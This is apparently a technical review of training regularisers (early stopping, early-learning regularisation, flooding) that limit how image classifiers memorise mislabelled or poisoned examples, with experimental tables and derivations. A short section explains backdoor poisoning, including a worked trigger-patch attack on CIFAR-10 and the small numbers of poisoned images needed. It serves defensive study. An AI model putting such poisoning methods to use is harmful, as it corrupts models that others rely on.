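# Training regularisers that limit memorisation of mislabelled and poisoned examples

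## How networks come to fit wrong and poisoned examples

A neural network that classifies images or texts learns from labelled examples. Each example pairs an input with a label, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output matches the labels. Training does not check whether the labels are correct. Some labels are wrong by accident. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) cites estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are corrupt. Other examples are bad because an attacker altered or planted them, which is called data poisoning.

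A large enough network can fit every wrong and poisoned example in its training set. A regulariser is a change to the training procedure meant to improve results on new inputs, even if the network then fits the training examples less closely. Early stopping and flooding are two regularisers that might help here, because they prevent a complete fit. Early stopping ends training before the training loss reaches its minimum, and flooding keeps the training loss from settling below a chosen floor. Whether either one keeps a network from memorising the bad examples depends largely on when during training the network learns them, which researchers disagree about.

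### Loss and error

A classifier spreads a total probability of 1 over the possible labels. The usual penalty, cross-entropy loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability *p* that the classifier gives to the label in the dataset:

loss = −ln *p*

Suppose a photograph is labelled "cat" and the network gives that label a probability of 0.6. No other label can have more than 0.4, so the network predicts "cat" and the example counts as correct, with a loss of 0.51. More training raises the probability to 0.99 and lowers the loss to 0.01, but the prediction stays the same.

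Training error is the share of training examples whose given label the network does not predict, and the cat photograph adds nothing to it at either moment. Training loss is the average penalty over all the examples, and the photograph's contribution to it has shrunk about fiftyfold. A network can therefore reach zero training error while its training loss can still fall a long way. Ordinary training keeps reducing the loss after that point. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020) argue in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* that this further reduction makes a model overconfident and worse on new data.

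Both quantities measure agreement with the given label, whether or not that label is correct. If the photograph of the cat is labelled "dog", a network that has learned what cats look like might give "dog" a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. Training uses gradient descent, which moves the weights in small steps that lower the loss, and the push on the score of the given label is proportional to 1 − *p*. That value is 0.99 for the mislabelled photograph and 0.01 for the correctly labelled cat that the network already fits well. After enough epochs (passes through the training set), the network usually fits the wrong label too, and the example's loss then looks like that of any other.

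### Networks can fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in two standard image datasets with a random one. The datasets were CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They kept the images, learning rates and other settings the same. Because the labels were now unrelated to the images, a network could fit them only by memorisation, which means fitting an example's given label without support from anything learned from other examples.

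| Network and dataset, no explicit regularisers | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

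When Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels, test accuracy was no better than guessing, and training took longer than with true labels by only a small constant factor. When they randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every training example, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labelling of *n* examples with *d* input values each. For their cropped version of CIFAR-10, that is about 102,000 weights, while their small Inception network had 1.6 million.

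The result shows that training can reach more than simple functions. If it could not, training error on random labels would be high. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the networks do not have a simple model class, even counting only the functions that training reaches in practice. A network's limited size therefore will not keep it from fitting bad examples.

Later work has confirmed the finding. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same random labelling of CIFAR-10. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images they grew more confident while contradicting one another, whereas networks trained on true labels mostly agreed. Memorising random labels thus doesn't teach networks a common rule that they can apply to new images. However, *What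 Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks pre-trained on random labels still learn properties of the data that can help with a later task, though under some conditions the pre-training hurts instead because the later layers have specialised.

### Patterns before noise

To see whether networks that can memorise everything do so from the start, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared training on real and random data, using MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In one experiment they trained a network for one epoch, 100 times, from different starting weights. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly nearly every time and others wrongly nearly every time. With random inputs, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. Some real examples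 are easy to learn, presumably because they share a pattern with many others.

Arpit and colleagues then randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels and followed accuracy through training. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell. They concluded that the network first learns the simple patterns of the correctly labelled data and then fits the noise. To support this, they also measured the share of images whose predicted class could be changed by an invisibly small alteration. The share rose sharply as the network began to fit the noise, as one would expect if it were bending its class boundaries around single examples.

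This basic evidence that networks fit wrong labels last has held up. Ketha and Ramaswamy saw the same early peak and later decline in accuracy in several kinds of network, including the newer ResNet-18. They add that the decline is partly superficial. A simple classifier applied to the network's inner layers usually loses less accuracy than the network itself, so those layers still hold much of what the network learned earlier. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) ran thousands of experiments and confirmed the findings of Zhang and Arpit, but only for synthetic wrong labels. For wrong labels gathered from the web, they report results that "may challenge our preconceptions".

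Studies agree less on how fast networks memorise examples than on the order in which they do so. Arpit and colleagues found that a larger dataset takes more epochs to fit, and that noise in the data worsens the slowdown. Attri and Guth found instead that networks reached 95% training accuracy in fewer epochs as the dataset grew. Their fitted curve gives roughly 12 epochs for true labels and 36 for random ones on the full 50,000 images, against 34 and 59 on a sixteenth of them. The two teams used different networks and settings, and Attri and Guth could remove the advantage of a larger dataset for images of random pixels by enlarging the training batches. Both studies found that networks fitted true labels faster than random ones, but the size of the gap seems to depend on the set-up, which makes it harder to know when to stop training so that the network has learned the true labels but not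 yet memorised the false ones.

### Random and patterned label noise

Most of these experiments used *symmetric* noise, in which each label changes with probability ε, and is equally likely to become any of the other *K* − 1 classes. In *asymmetric* noise, the errors follow a pattern between classes, such as trucks being mislabelled as automobiles. In *instance-dependent* noise, the chance of an error also depends on the image, so a blurred truck is more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one.

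Human errors are of this last kind. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid three online workers to label each CIFAR-10 training image. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote cut that to 9.03%. The mistakes were concentrated in similar-looking classes, especially trucks and automobiles. For web noise, Jiang and colleagues note that a wrongly labelled image from a search engine tends to resemble genuine examples of its labelled class, and may show something that belongs to none of the classes.

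Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2021) show in *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels via Regularization between Representations* that, under symmetric noise, a classifier's expected error on noisy labels is a linear function of its expected error on true labels. The slope is 1 − ε*K*/(*K* − 1), where ε is the noise rate and *K* is the number of classes, so with ten classes and 40% noise it is 0.56. As long as the slope is positive, the classifier that does best on the true labels also does best on the noisy ones, and the harm comes from memorising individual errors in a finite training set. This relation does not hold under asymmetric noise, where a network can lower its loss by learning the error as a rule, without memorising any examples.

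There is some direct evidence that networks partly learn patterned label noise as a pattern, rather than memorising each wrong example. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) estimates how much a network's chance of predicting an example's label depends on having that example in the training set. A fair number of synthetic class-dependent errors scored low, meaning the network would have predicted the wrong label even without training on them. Human errors scored low less often, contrary to what the researchers expected, so human mistakes may not be the easiest kind to learn as a pattern.

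### Poisoned examples

An attacker who can write to the training set may be after different things:

- **Lower accuracy overall.** The attacker adds enough misleading examples to make the model worse across the board.
- **A different output on one chosen input.** One particular photograph or file gets the wrong label, and the model otherwise works as before.
- **A backdoor.** The model handles ordinary inputs normally but gives the attacker's chosen output whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern or an odd phrase.

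Most of what follows is about backdoors, and an invented example with CIFAR-10 will introduce the terms. An attacker takes 500 of the 50,000 training images, none showing an airplane, pastes a white square into the corner of each and changes the labels to "airplane", which gives a poisoning rate of 1%. After training, the defender measures clean accuracy on the 10,000 ordinary test images and sees nothing unusual. The attacker then pastes the square on the 9,000 test images that don't show airplanes. If the network classifies 8,910 of them as "airplane", the attack success rate (ASR) is 99%.

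This is a *dirty-label* attack, and a person looking through the data could catch it, since a frog labelled "airplane" is plainly wrong. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker puts the trigger only on images that do show airplanes and leaves the labels alone. Some attackers also distort the airplane to make the network rely more on the trigger.

A network can learn a backdoor from very few poisoned examples. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tried six attacks on CIFAR-10, and four had an attack success rate (ASR) of nearly 100% when 0.5% of the training images (250) were poisoned. Some strong attacks worked with 50 or 100 poisoned images.

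### Penalising weights and acting on the loss

The oldest regularisers act on the weights. Weight decay, in its simplest form, adds the sum of the squared weights, times a constant λ, to the loss, which pulls every weight towards zero. As Ishida and colleagues point out, this assumes that good weights lie near zero. Choosing λ does not fix the final training loss, and in a large network a mild penalty still lets that loss approach zero.

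Such a penalty does not reliably prevent memorisation either. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of its random labels with both weight decay and dropout (switching off random units during training) on, although AlexNet on CIFAR-10 failed to fit random labels once they turned weight decay on. In Arpit and colleagues' comparison, dropout limited the fit to random labels better than the other regularisers did, while only slightly reducing performance on real data. They argued that regularisers control the *speed* of memorisation even where they do not prevent it.

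Early stopping and flooding limit how closely the network fits the training data, without constraining the weights directly. The limit applies to the average fit over the whole training set, which contains no information about which labels are true. Any selectivity must therefore come from the order in which the network learns its examples.

Networks learn patterns first and random wrong labels later. A backdoor doesn't fit neatly into this order because its examples are both mislabelled and part of a pattern. The frog labelled "airplane" is as wrong as any other mislabelled frog, but it shares its square and its label with 499 other images. The square is a much simpler pattern than the shape of an airplane, so the network may learn it early.

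There are three views on when a network learns poisoned examples. The first is that it learns them late, like other wrong labels, so a defender can avoid them by fitting less and will distrust the examples with the highest loss. Li and colleagues hold that it learns backdoored examples early, because the trigger is so easy to learn, and that a defender can identify them by their low loss. The third view is that the order varies with the attack and the training set-up, and that no defence should depend on it. If attackers can influence the order, a defender who relies on either of the first two views may discard clean data and keep the poison.

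## Early stopping: the case that wrong labels are learned last

Early stopping protects against label noise if the examples the network still fits poorly when training ends are mostly mislabelled. Arpit and colleagues saw networks fit mislabelled examples last, and there is a good theoretical reason to expect this when the errors are random.

### Two speeds of fitting in least squares

The effect already appears in linear regression. Let *X* be a matrix with one row of input values per training example, *y* the list of labels written as numbers (say +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog), and *w* the weights. The model predicts *Xw*, and the loss is ½‖*y* − *Xw*‖². Gradient descent starts from *w* = 0 and takes steps of size η:

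*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + η*X*ᵀ(*y* − *Xw*ₜ)

Write *e*ₜ = *y* − *Xw*ₜ for the part of the labels that the model has not yet fitted. Multiplying the update by *X* and subtracting it from *y* gives

*e*ₜ₊₁ = (*I* − η*XX*ᵀ)*e*ₜ

The matrix *XX*ᵀ records how similar each pair of training inputs is. Each of its eigenvectors is a pattern of labels across the training set, and a training step shrinks the unfitted part of that pattern without mixing it with the others. If the eigenvalue is λ, every step multiplies the unfitted part by 1 − *r*, where *r* = ηλ. With *r* between 0 and 1, the fitted share after *t* steps is therefore

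1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ

Suppose the true pattern lies in a direction with *r* = 0.1 and the label errors lie in directions with *r* = 0.001.

| Steps | Share of signal fitted | Share of noise fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% | 4.9% |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 39.4% |
| 5,000 | nearly 100% | 99.3% |

A model stopped at step 50 has learned almost all of the signal and very little of the noise, but this advantage is gone by step 5,000.

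The signal gets the large eigenvalue because many similar inputs share it. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 photographs, the cats resemble one another and so do the dogs. A weight change that raises one cat's score raises the score of nearly every cat, so the model quickly fits the pattern "cats +1, dogs −1". Giving one cat a different score from its neighbours takes many more steps, because the model must use the small differences between them. If a fifth of the cats are mislabelled, their average label falls from 1 to 0.6 but stays positive. The rest of the error spreads roughly evenly over all 1,000 directions, so the two directions that describe the groups contain only about 0.2% of it.

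Weight decay also favours the large eigenvalues, but it separates them from the small ones less sharply than early stopping does. With a penalty (*c*/2)‖*w*‖² and η*c* = 0.02, a model trained to convergence fits a share *r*/(*r* + 0.02) of each direction, which is 83% of the signal and 4.8% of the noise.

This calculation does not depend on which labels are true. The model fits a direction quickly when many similar inputs support it, so it also quickly fits an error that many similar examples share.

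### A guarantee for wide networks

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, extended the argument to neural networks. They assume the following:

- The inputs are vectors of length 1 in *K* clusters of similar size. Each input lies within a small distance ε₀ of its cluster's centre, and all members of a cluster truly belong to the same class.
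- Each class has a number between −1 and 1 as its label, and the numbers of any two classes are at least δ apart.
- In every cluster, the share of wrong labels ρ is at most δ/8.
- The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function. Gradient descent on the squared loss trains only the weights into that layer, from a random start. The layer must be wide, but the required width depends on the clusters and does not grow with the number of examples.

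Under these conditions, with high probability, the network at some early step assigns the true class to every input within ε₀ of a cluster centre, including the mislabelled training examples. This takes at most on the order of *K* steps, up to factors that depend on how distinct the centres are.

The proof follows the least-squares argument. Close to its starting weights, a wide network behaves almost like a linear model, with the Jacobian replacing *X*. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each training output with respect to each weight. Inputs in the same cluster have nearly identical rows in this matrix, so about *K* of its singular values are large and the rest are small. The gap between the true labels and the predictions lies in the directions with large singular values, while the label errors lie mostly in the directions with small ones.

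The limit on ρ also fits this picture. In the large directions, the network's predictions move towards each cluster's average label. Labels lie between −1 and 1, so wrong ones can shift that average by at most 2ρ, which is δ/4 or less. The nearest other class label is at least δ from the true one, so the average stays closest to the true label.

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak also proved that for a network to fit labels that differ by δ on two inputs ε₀ apart, its weights must move a distance of at least order δ/ε₀ from their starting values. Memorising one wrong label among nearly identical, correctly labelled examples therefore requires a large change to the weights.

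Their experiments went beyond the theorem's conditions. On MNIST with half the labels randomised, a four-layer network stopped early still predicted the true labels of nearly all its training images. On CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels randomised, the losses of individual clean and corrupted examples were approximately separable after early stopping, but at 50% they overlapped. They also computed the Jacobian for 10,000 images of airplanes and automobiles, and found only 10 to 20 singular values larger than a tenth of the largest.

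That last result suggests that the low-dimensional structure is real. Other assumptions fit practice poorly:

- Photographs do not form tight clusters that each belong to one class. Some trucks look more like automobiles than like other trucks.
- Real datasets contain groups of very different sizes, and a small group has a smaller eigenvalue. The network may learn it as slowly as it learns noise.
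- Human errors concentrate in confusing images, so the share of wrong labels in some groups can exceed any limit that holds on average.
- Practitioners train all the layers of deep networks, usually with cross-entropy.

The permitted amount of noise is also small. Two classes can have the labels −1 and 1, so δ = 2 and up to 25% of the labels in a cluster may be wrong. Ten classes have to share the same interval, so δ is at most 2/9 and the permitted noise is at most about 2.8%. Experiments commonly use 20% to 80% noise. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why networks resist random errors than for estimating how much noise a real network can tolerate.

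### Early-learning regularisation

Cheng and colleagues point out that early stopping leaves the network underfitted on clean examples if the stopping point is badly tuned. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) tried to keep what the network learns early while letting training continue.

The analysis begins with a theorem about a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy on two overlapping clouds of points, some with random labels. At first, the classifier's predictions are about equally uncertain for every example, so all the examples pull on the weights with similar strength. Correctly labelled examples are in the majority, so they determine the direction in which the weights move. As the classifier learns, their pull weakens and the pull of the mislabelled ones grows until it dominates and the classifier memorises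 them. For the early phase, the theorem guarantees only that accuracy on the mislabelled examples rises above its starting value.

This account suggests two remedies, which are to keep up the pull of the clean examples and to cancel that of the mislabelled ones. Early-learning regularisation (ELR) attempts both. For each training example *i*, it stores a target, which is a running average of the network's own past predictions:

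**t**ᵢ ← β**t**ᵢ + (1 − β)**p**ᵢ

Here **p**ᵢ is the current list of class probabilities, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the target changes. The loss for *n* examples is then

cross-entropy + (λ/*n*) Σᵢ log(1 − ⟨**p**ᵢ, **t**ᵢ⟩)

where λ is now the strength of the regulariser. The inner product ⟨**p**, **t**⟩ is close to 1 when the prediction and the target both put nearly all their probability on the same class. The logarithm then becomes very negative, so minimising the loss pushes the network to agree with its earlier predictions.

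To see the effect on the gradient, consider two cat photographs, one labelled "cat" and the other "dog". Early in training, the network and the targets both give each photograph a probability of 0.9 for "cat". The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the "cat" score is the predicted probability minus the label's value, which is 1 for the first photograph and 0 for the second. A positive gradient lowers the score at the next step. By Liu and colleagues' formula, the extra term contributes −0.4λ for both photographs. The last column uses λ = 2.

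| Cat photograph labelled | Cross-entropy alone | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 | −0.1 − 0.8 = −0.9 |
| "dog" | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |

With cross-entropy alone, the mislabelled photograph pulls nine times as hard as the correct one. The regulariser reverses that ratio.

Liu and colleagues report large gains in test accuracy over cross-entropy training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The cross-entropy results come from an earlier paper by other researchers, who used the same kind of network, but differences in training details may explain some of the gain.

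| Dataset and label noise | Cross-entropy | ELR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 86.98% | 91.16% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | 81.88% | 89.15% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 53.82% | 73.86% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 80.11% | 90.12% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | 48.20% | 68.28% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 18.10% | 29.78% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 40% | 42.74% | 73.26% |

A stronger version, ELR+, adds a second network, averages the weights over training, and uses mixup, which trains on blends of two images. These additions matter most under heavy noise. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, they raised accuracy from 90.83% to 93.68% at 40% symmetric noise and from 72.54% to 88.62% at 80%.

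The method depends on the early predictions being right. If the network has already learned to classify some trucks as automobiles, the targets contain that mistake and the extra term reinforces it.

### Choosing when to stop

Plain early stopping works best when training stops at the epoch where accuracy on true labels peaks, but someone with only noisy data cannot observe that peak directly. The training loss is little help because it keeps falling as the network moves from learning patterns to memorising errors.

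The usual way to decide when to end training is to hold out some examples and stop when accuracy on them starts to fall. This may still work if the held-out labels come from the same noisy source. Toner (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, argues that accuracy on a noisy validation set gives a nearly optimal stopping point in many typical settings. Cheng and colleagues' linear relation for symmetric noise helps explain why, since it implies that accuracy on noisy labels and accuracy on true labels peak, on average, at the same epoch.

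With ten classes and 40% noise, though, the noisy signal is only 0.56 times as strong as the clean one. If the defender holds out 5% of CIFAR-10 (2,500 images), each accuracy reading has a standard error of about one percentage point. A larger validation set gives a clearer signal but leaves fewer examples to train on.

*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) presents Label Wave, a method that needs no held-out data. It counts the training examples whose predicted class changed since the previous epoch, averages this count over several epochs, and selects the model at the first local minimum. The count falls while the network learns the main patterns, then rises when it starts to fit mislabelled examples, because fitting them disturbs its predictions on others. In one of the paper's experiments, fewer than half of the clean training examples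 still kept a correct prediction for eight epochs in a row after that point.

Yuan and colleagues compared the model their method selected with the best model from any epoch, which they identified using the true test labels. With 20% to 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the selected model's test accuracy was less than one percentage point lower. They also compared the method with holding out part of the training set. The table gives test accuracy at 40% symmetric noise.

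| Training method and dataset | 5% held out | 30% held out | Label Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, CIFAR-10 | 80.29% | 77.38% | 81.61% |
| ELR, CIFAR-10 | 90.23% | 87.24% | 90.45% |
| Cross-entropy, CIFAR-100 | 49.69% | 43.65% | 50.96% |
| ELR, CIFAR-100 | 64.53% | 57.49% | 65.36% |

Much of the advantage over the larger validation sets probably comes from training on more data. The gain over a 5% hold-out is about a point for cross-entropy, and for ELR on CIFAR-10 it is smaller than the variation between runs.

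The difference between the training methods is much larger. Even with Label Wave's stopping point, cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 ends almost nine points below ELR. Stopping at the right moment prevents further damage, but the network also stops learning from the clean examples it has not yet fitted.

### Patterned and human errors

Early stopping works better when label errors are random than when they follow a pattern. Patterned errors give many similar examples the same wrong label, so part of the noise lies in the directions that the network fits quickly.

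Cheng and colleagues' bound on a classifier's error contains a matching term, a bias from asymmetric noise weighted by ε/(1 − ε), where ε is the noise rate. This bias does not shrink as the dataset grows, unlike the part of the bound that reflects the limited size of the training set. The weight is 0.11 when the noise rate is 10% and 0.67 when it is 40%. For symmetric noise, the bias is zero.

Early learning still works when label errors follow a pattern, as long as the true label keeps a clear majority among similar examples. With 40% asymmetric noise, at least 60% of the trucks are still labelled "truck". This is probably why ELR does about as well with this noise as with symmetric noise, and even better on CIFAR-100. If most of the trucks in some group were labelled "automobile", the network would learn the error first.

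Noise that depends on the image can produce such groups at a lower overall rate, because it concentrates errors in certain images. Yuan and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 show what happens as this noise increases:

| Share of wrong labels, image-dependent noise | Best accuracy at any epoch | Accuracy at the Label Wave epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.28% | 83.99% |
| 40% | 77.69% | 76.81% |
| 60% | 46.80% | 45.92% |
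| 80% | 20.59% | 20.08% |

Label Wave stays within one percentage point of the best epoch's accuracy throughout, but the best epoch itself becomes poor. At 80% noise it reaches 20.59%, compared with 37.46% for symmetric noise at the same rate. The network has already learned many of the errors by the time it has learned anything useful.

Human labels fall between these cases. Yuan and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 labels that Wei and colleagues collected from online workers. With one worker's label per image, the best epoch reached about 83% accuracy. With the noisiest selection of those labels, where roughly 40% are wrong, it reached 76.23%, slightly below the result for artificial image-dependent noise at 40%. Stopping with Label Wave came within half a percentage point of the best epoch's accuracy on all the human-labelled sets.

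ELR's gains are smaller on real errors too. Clothing1M contains a million images from shopping websites, with labels derived from the surrounding text, and an estimated 38.5% of the labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues report 72.87% accuracy for ELR and 74.81% for ELR+, against 69.10% for cross-entropy. ELR's gain is under four points, compared with seven to ten points on CIFAR-10 at 40% artificial noise. All the networks in the Clothing1M comparison were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have left less room for improvement.

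### Recent tests of the early-learning claim

Researchers still build methods on the claim that networks learn clean examples first. The small-loss rule, for example, treats examples with a consistently low loss as correctly labelled. *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes this rule as a cornerstone of many algorithms for noisy labels.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) supports the claim that wrong labels are learned last when the errors are random. It followed multilayer perceptrons, which are simple fully connected networks, through 200 epochs. At epoch 5, the networks still predicted the true label for 96.3% of the corrupted examples when the noise level was 20%, and for 82.8% when it was 80%. They had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels by then, compared with 96% to 98% by epoch 200. The separation was very clear, but test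 accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, so the best stopping point came within the first 3% of training.

There is at least one exception. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks trained on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones, as did a three-layer network trained on MNIST. In both cases each training step used the whole dataset, whereas ordinary training uses small random batches. The paper suggests that this happens because a mislabelled example can produce a larger gradient than a clean one from the start of training. The usual order therefore seems to depend on common training set-ups, and a defender with an unusual one should check the order before relying on early stopping.

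A more serious challenge is that memorisation, even if it comes late, may do no harm. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images. A fifth of the images showed automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. In small or shallow networks, accuracy on new cats and dogs eventually fell as the network memorised the automobiles. Larger and deeper networks reached their best accuracy after they had fitted every random label, and hardly declined afterwards. The result held when they switched from squared loss to cross-entropy with altered copies of the images, and when they randomised the labels of cats and dogs instead of automobiles.

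They then worked out when stopping helps in a simpler model, a kernel method. It predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to each training input, and the measure of similarity stays fixed during training. In their synthetic task, a share ε of the labels is random and the others follow a linear rule. With many input dimensions, the similarity measure splits into two parts. A linear part of strength μ₁ learns the rule and affects predictions everywhere. A nonlinear part of strength μ⋆ mostly ties each training example to itself, so the model can fit a random label with little effect on new inputs. Early stopping improves accuracy exactly when

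μ₁/μ⋆ > [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2)

The threshold is 0.83 when 20% of the labels are random and 0.44 when half are, so heavier noise makes stopping useful for more kernels. For one kernel mapped in detail, stopping starts to help once about 26% of the labels are random, and the benefit is typically only a few tenths of a percentage point. In this model, well-chosen weight decay does slightly better than the best stopping time.

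The least-squares calculation shows when a model fits the noise, and the kernel result shows that the harm depends on whether fitting a wrong label changes predictions on other inputs. Large networks may be able to fit wrong labels with almost no effect on other predictions, though Boncoraglio and Zdeborová say their theory does not show how a network would learn to do this.

The cat-and-dog study does not overturn the earlier evidence that accuracy falls late in training. Liu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both saw similar deep residual networks get worse as they memorised wrong labels, but with ten or more classes and often much heavier noise. With two classes, a random label is right half the time, so randomising a fifth of the cat and dog labels makes only about a tenth of them wrong. Early stopping therefore seems most useful for smaller networks and heavy random noise, and less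 necessary for large networks with mild noise. All these studies measure harm by accuracy on ordinary inputs, which would not reveal a backdoor.

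## Flooding: keeping the training loss above a floor

Flooding holds the training loss near a chosen positive value, the flood level *b*. Unlike early stopping, it lets training continue. Ishida and colleagues designed it to counter ordinary overfitting, and they tested it with wrong labels only on small artificial datasets.

### The flooded objective

Ordinary training minimises the training loss *J*. Flooding minimises

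*J̃* = |*J* − *b*| + *b*

While *J* is above *b*, this equals *J* and nothing changes. Once *J* falls below *b*, the expression becomes 2*b* − *J*, which grows as *J* shrinks, so minimising it means raising *J*. The weight update is therefore

*w* ← *w* − η · sign(*J* − *b*) · ∇*J*

where η is the step size and ∇*J* is the gradient of the ordinary loss. With *b* = 0.10, a loss of 0.30 leads to a normal descent step. A loss of 0.08 gives a flooded loss of 0.12, and the step goes uphill. Only the direction of the step changes at the floor, not its size, so the loss keeps crossing *b* without coming to rest there. Adding *b* back outside the absolute value has no effect on the gradient. It only makes the flooded and ordinary losses agree above the floor.

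In code, flooding takes one extra line between computing the loss and computing the gradient:

```
flood = (loss - b).abs() + b
```

The program then differentiates `flood` instead of `loss`. This adds almost no computation and works with any gradient-based optimiser. Flooding has no effect, however, if the training loss never falls to the floor. Holland and Nakatani (2023) saw this in *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding* when they trained a linear classifier on data that no straight line can separate. The loss stayed above the floor of 0.25, so the result was identical to ordinary training.

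Most training uses small batches, and the code compares *b* with the loss of the current batch, not with the loss over the whole dataset. If the dataset splits into *M* equal batches with losses *J*₁ to *J*_M, the absolute value's convexity gives

|*J* − *b*| + *b* ≤ (1/*M*) Σₘ (|*J*ₘ − *b*| + *b*)

Mini-batch training minimises an upper bound on the flooded loss. Take two batches with losses of 0.1 and 0.3 and a floor of 0.2. The loss over both is 0.2, which equals the floor, so the flooded loss is also 0.2. But each batch is 0.1 away from the floor, so the upper bound is 0.3, and training performs gradient ascent on the first batch and descent on the second. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *iFlood* that the gap between the bound and the flooded loss widens as batches shrink, and that chance then has more influence on which steps use gradient ascent.

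### A theorem about estimating risk

Ishida and colleagues support flooding with a theorem about mean squared error. For a fixed classifier *g*, the risk *R* is the expected loss on new examples, and the average training loss *R̂* estimates *R*. Flooding replaces this estimate with *R̃* = |*R̂* − *b*| + *b*. They prove that if *b* ≤ *R*, the mean squared error of *R̃* is no larger than that of *R̂*. It is strictly smaller if *b* < *R* and *R̂* has some chance of falling below *b*.

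The proof needs only the case *R̂* < *b*, because the two estimates are otherwise equal. In that case *R̃* = 2*b* − *R̂*, and the difference between the squared errors is

(*R̂* − *R*)² − (2*b* − *R̂* − *R*)² = 4(*b* − *R̂*)(*R* − *b*)

Both factors on the right are non-negative when *R̂* < *b* ≤ *R*, so the flooded estimate is at least as close to the true risk as the original. Averaging over possible training sets gives the theorem. For example, if the true risk is 0.5, the floor is 0.2 and the training loss is 0.1, the flooded estimate is 0.3 and the error falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

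The theorem concerns the risk estimate of a fixed classifier, chosen without looking at the training set. With 50,000 examples, such a classifier's training loss would rarely be far below its risk, so flooding would hardly matter. In practice, the training loss falls far below the risk because training has fitted the network to those examples. A better risk estimate for each fixed classifier does not imply that training will find a better classifier, because every network with a training loss of exactly *b* minimises the flooded objective, however well it performs on new inputs.

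The risk *R* in the theorem is also defined over data from the same source as the training set. If that source has wrong labels, *R* also measures agreement with them, so evidence that flooding helps under label noise has to come from experiments.

### Tests with flipped labels

Ishida and colleagues made three artificial two-class datasets, each with only 100 or 200 training examples:

- **Two Gaussians:** two overlapping clouds of points in ten dimensions.
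- **Spiral:** two interleaved spirals in a plane.
- **Sinusoid:** points in a plane on either side of a wavy boundary.

The experiments trained a fully connected network for 500 epochs on data with 1%, 5% or 10% of the labels flipped at random. Flood levels ranged from 0 to 0.50. The best validation accuracy determined which flood level to keep and, for early stopping, which epoch. The table gives average test accuracy over ten trials, and its last column gives the average flood level chosen when flooding was used alone.

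| Dataset, labels flipped | Neither | Early stopping | Flooding | Both | Chosen *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians, 1% | 90.52% | 90.41% | 92.13% | 92.13% | 0.17 |
| Two Gaussians, 5% | 84.79% | 85.85% | 88.03% | 88.15% | 0.22 |
| Two Gaussians, 10% | 78.44% | 81.09% | 83.59% | 83.87% | 0.32 |
| Spiral, 1% | 97.72% | 97.72% | 98.72% | 98.26% | 0.03 |
| Spiral, 5% | 89.94% | 91.37% | 93.90% | 93.51% | 0.12 |
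| Spiral, 10% | 82.38% | 84.48% | 87.64% | 88.01% | 0.24 |
| Sinusoid, 1% | 94.62% | 94.52% | 94.66% | 95.42% | 0.05 |
| Sinusoid, 5% | 87.85% | 90.56% | 90.19% | 91.16% | 0.11 |
| Sinusoid, 10% | 78.47% | 83.88% | 85.78% | 85.10% | 0.25 |

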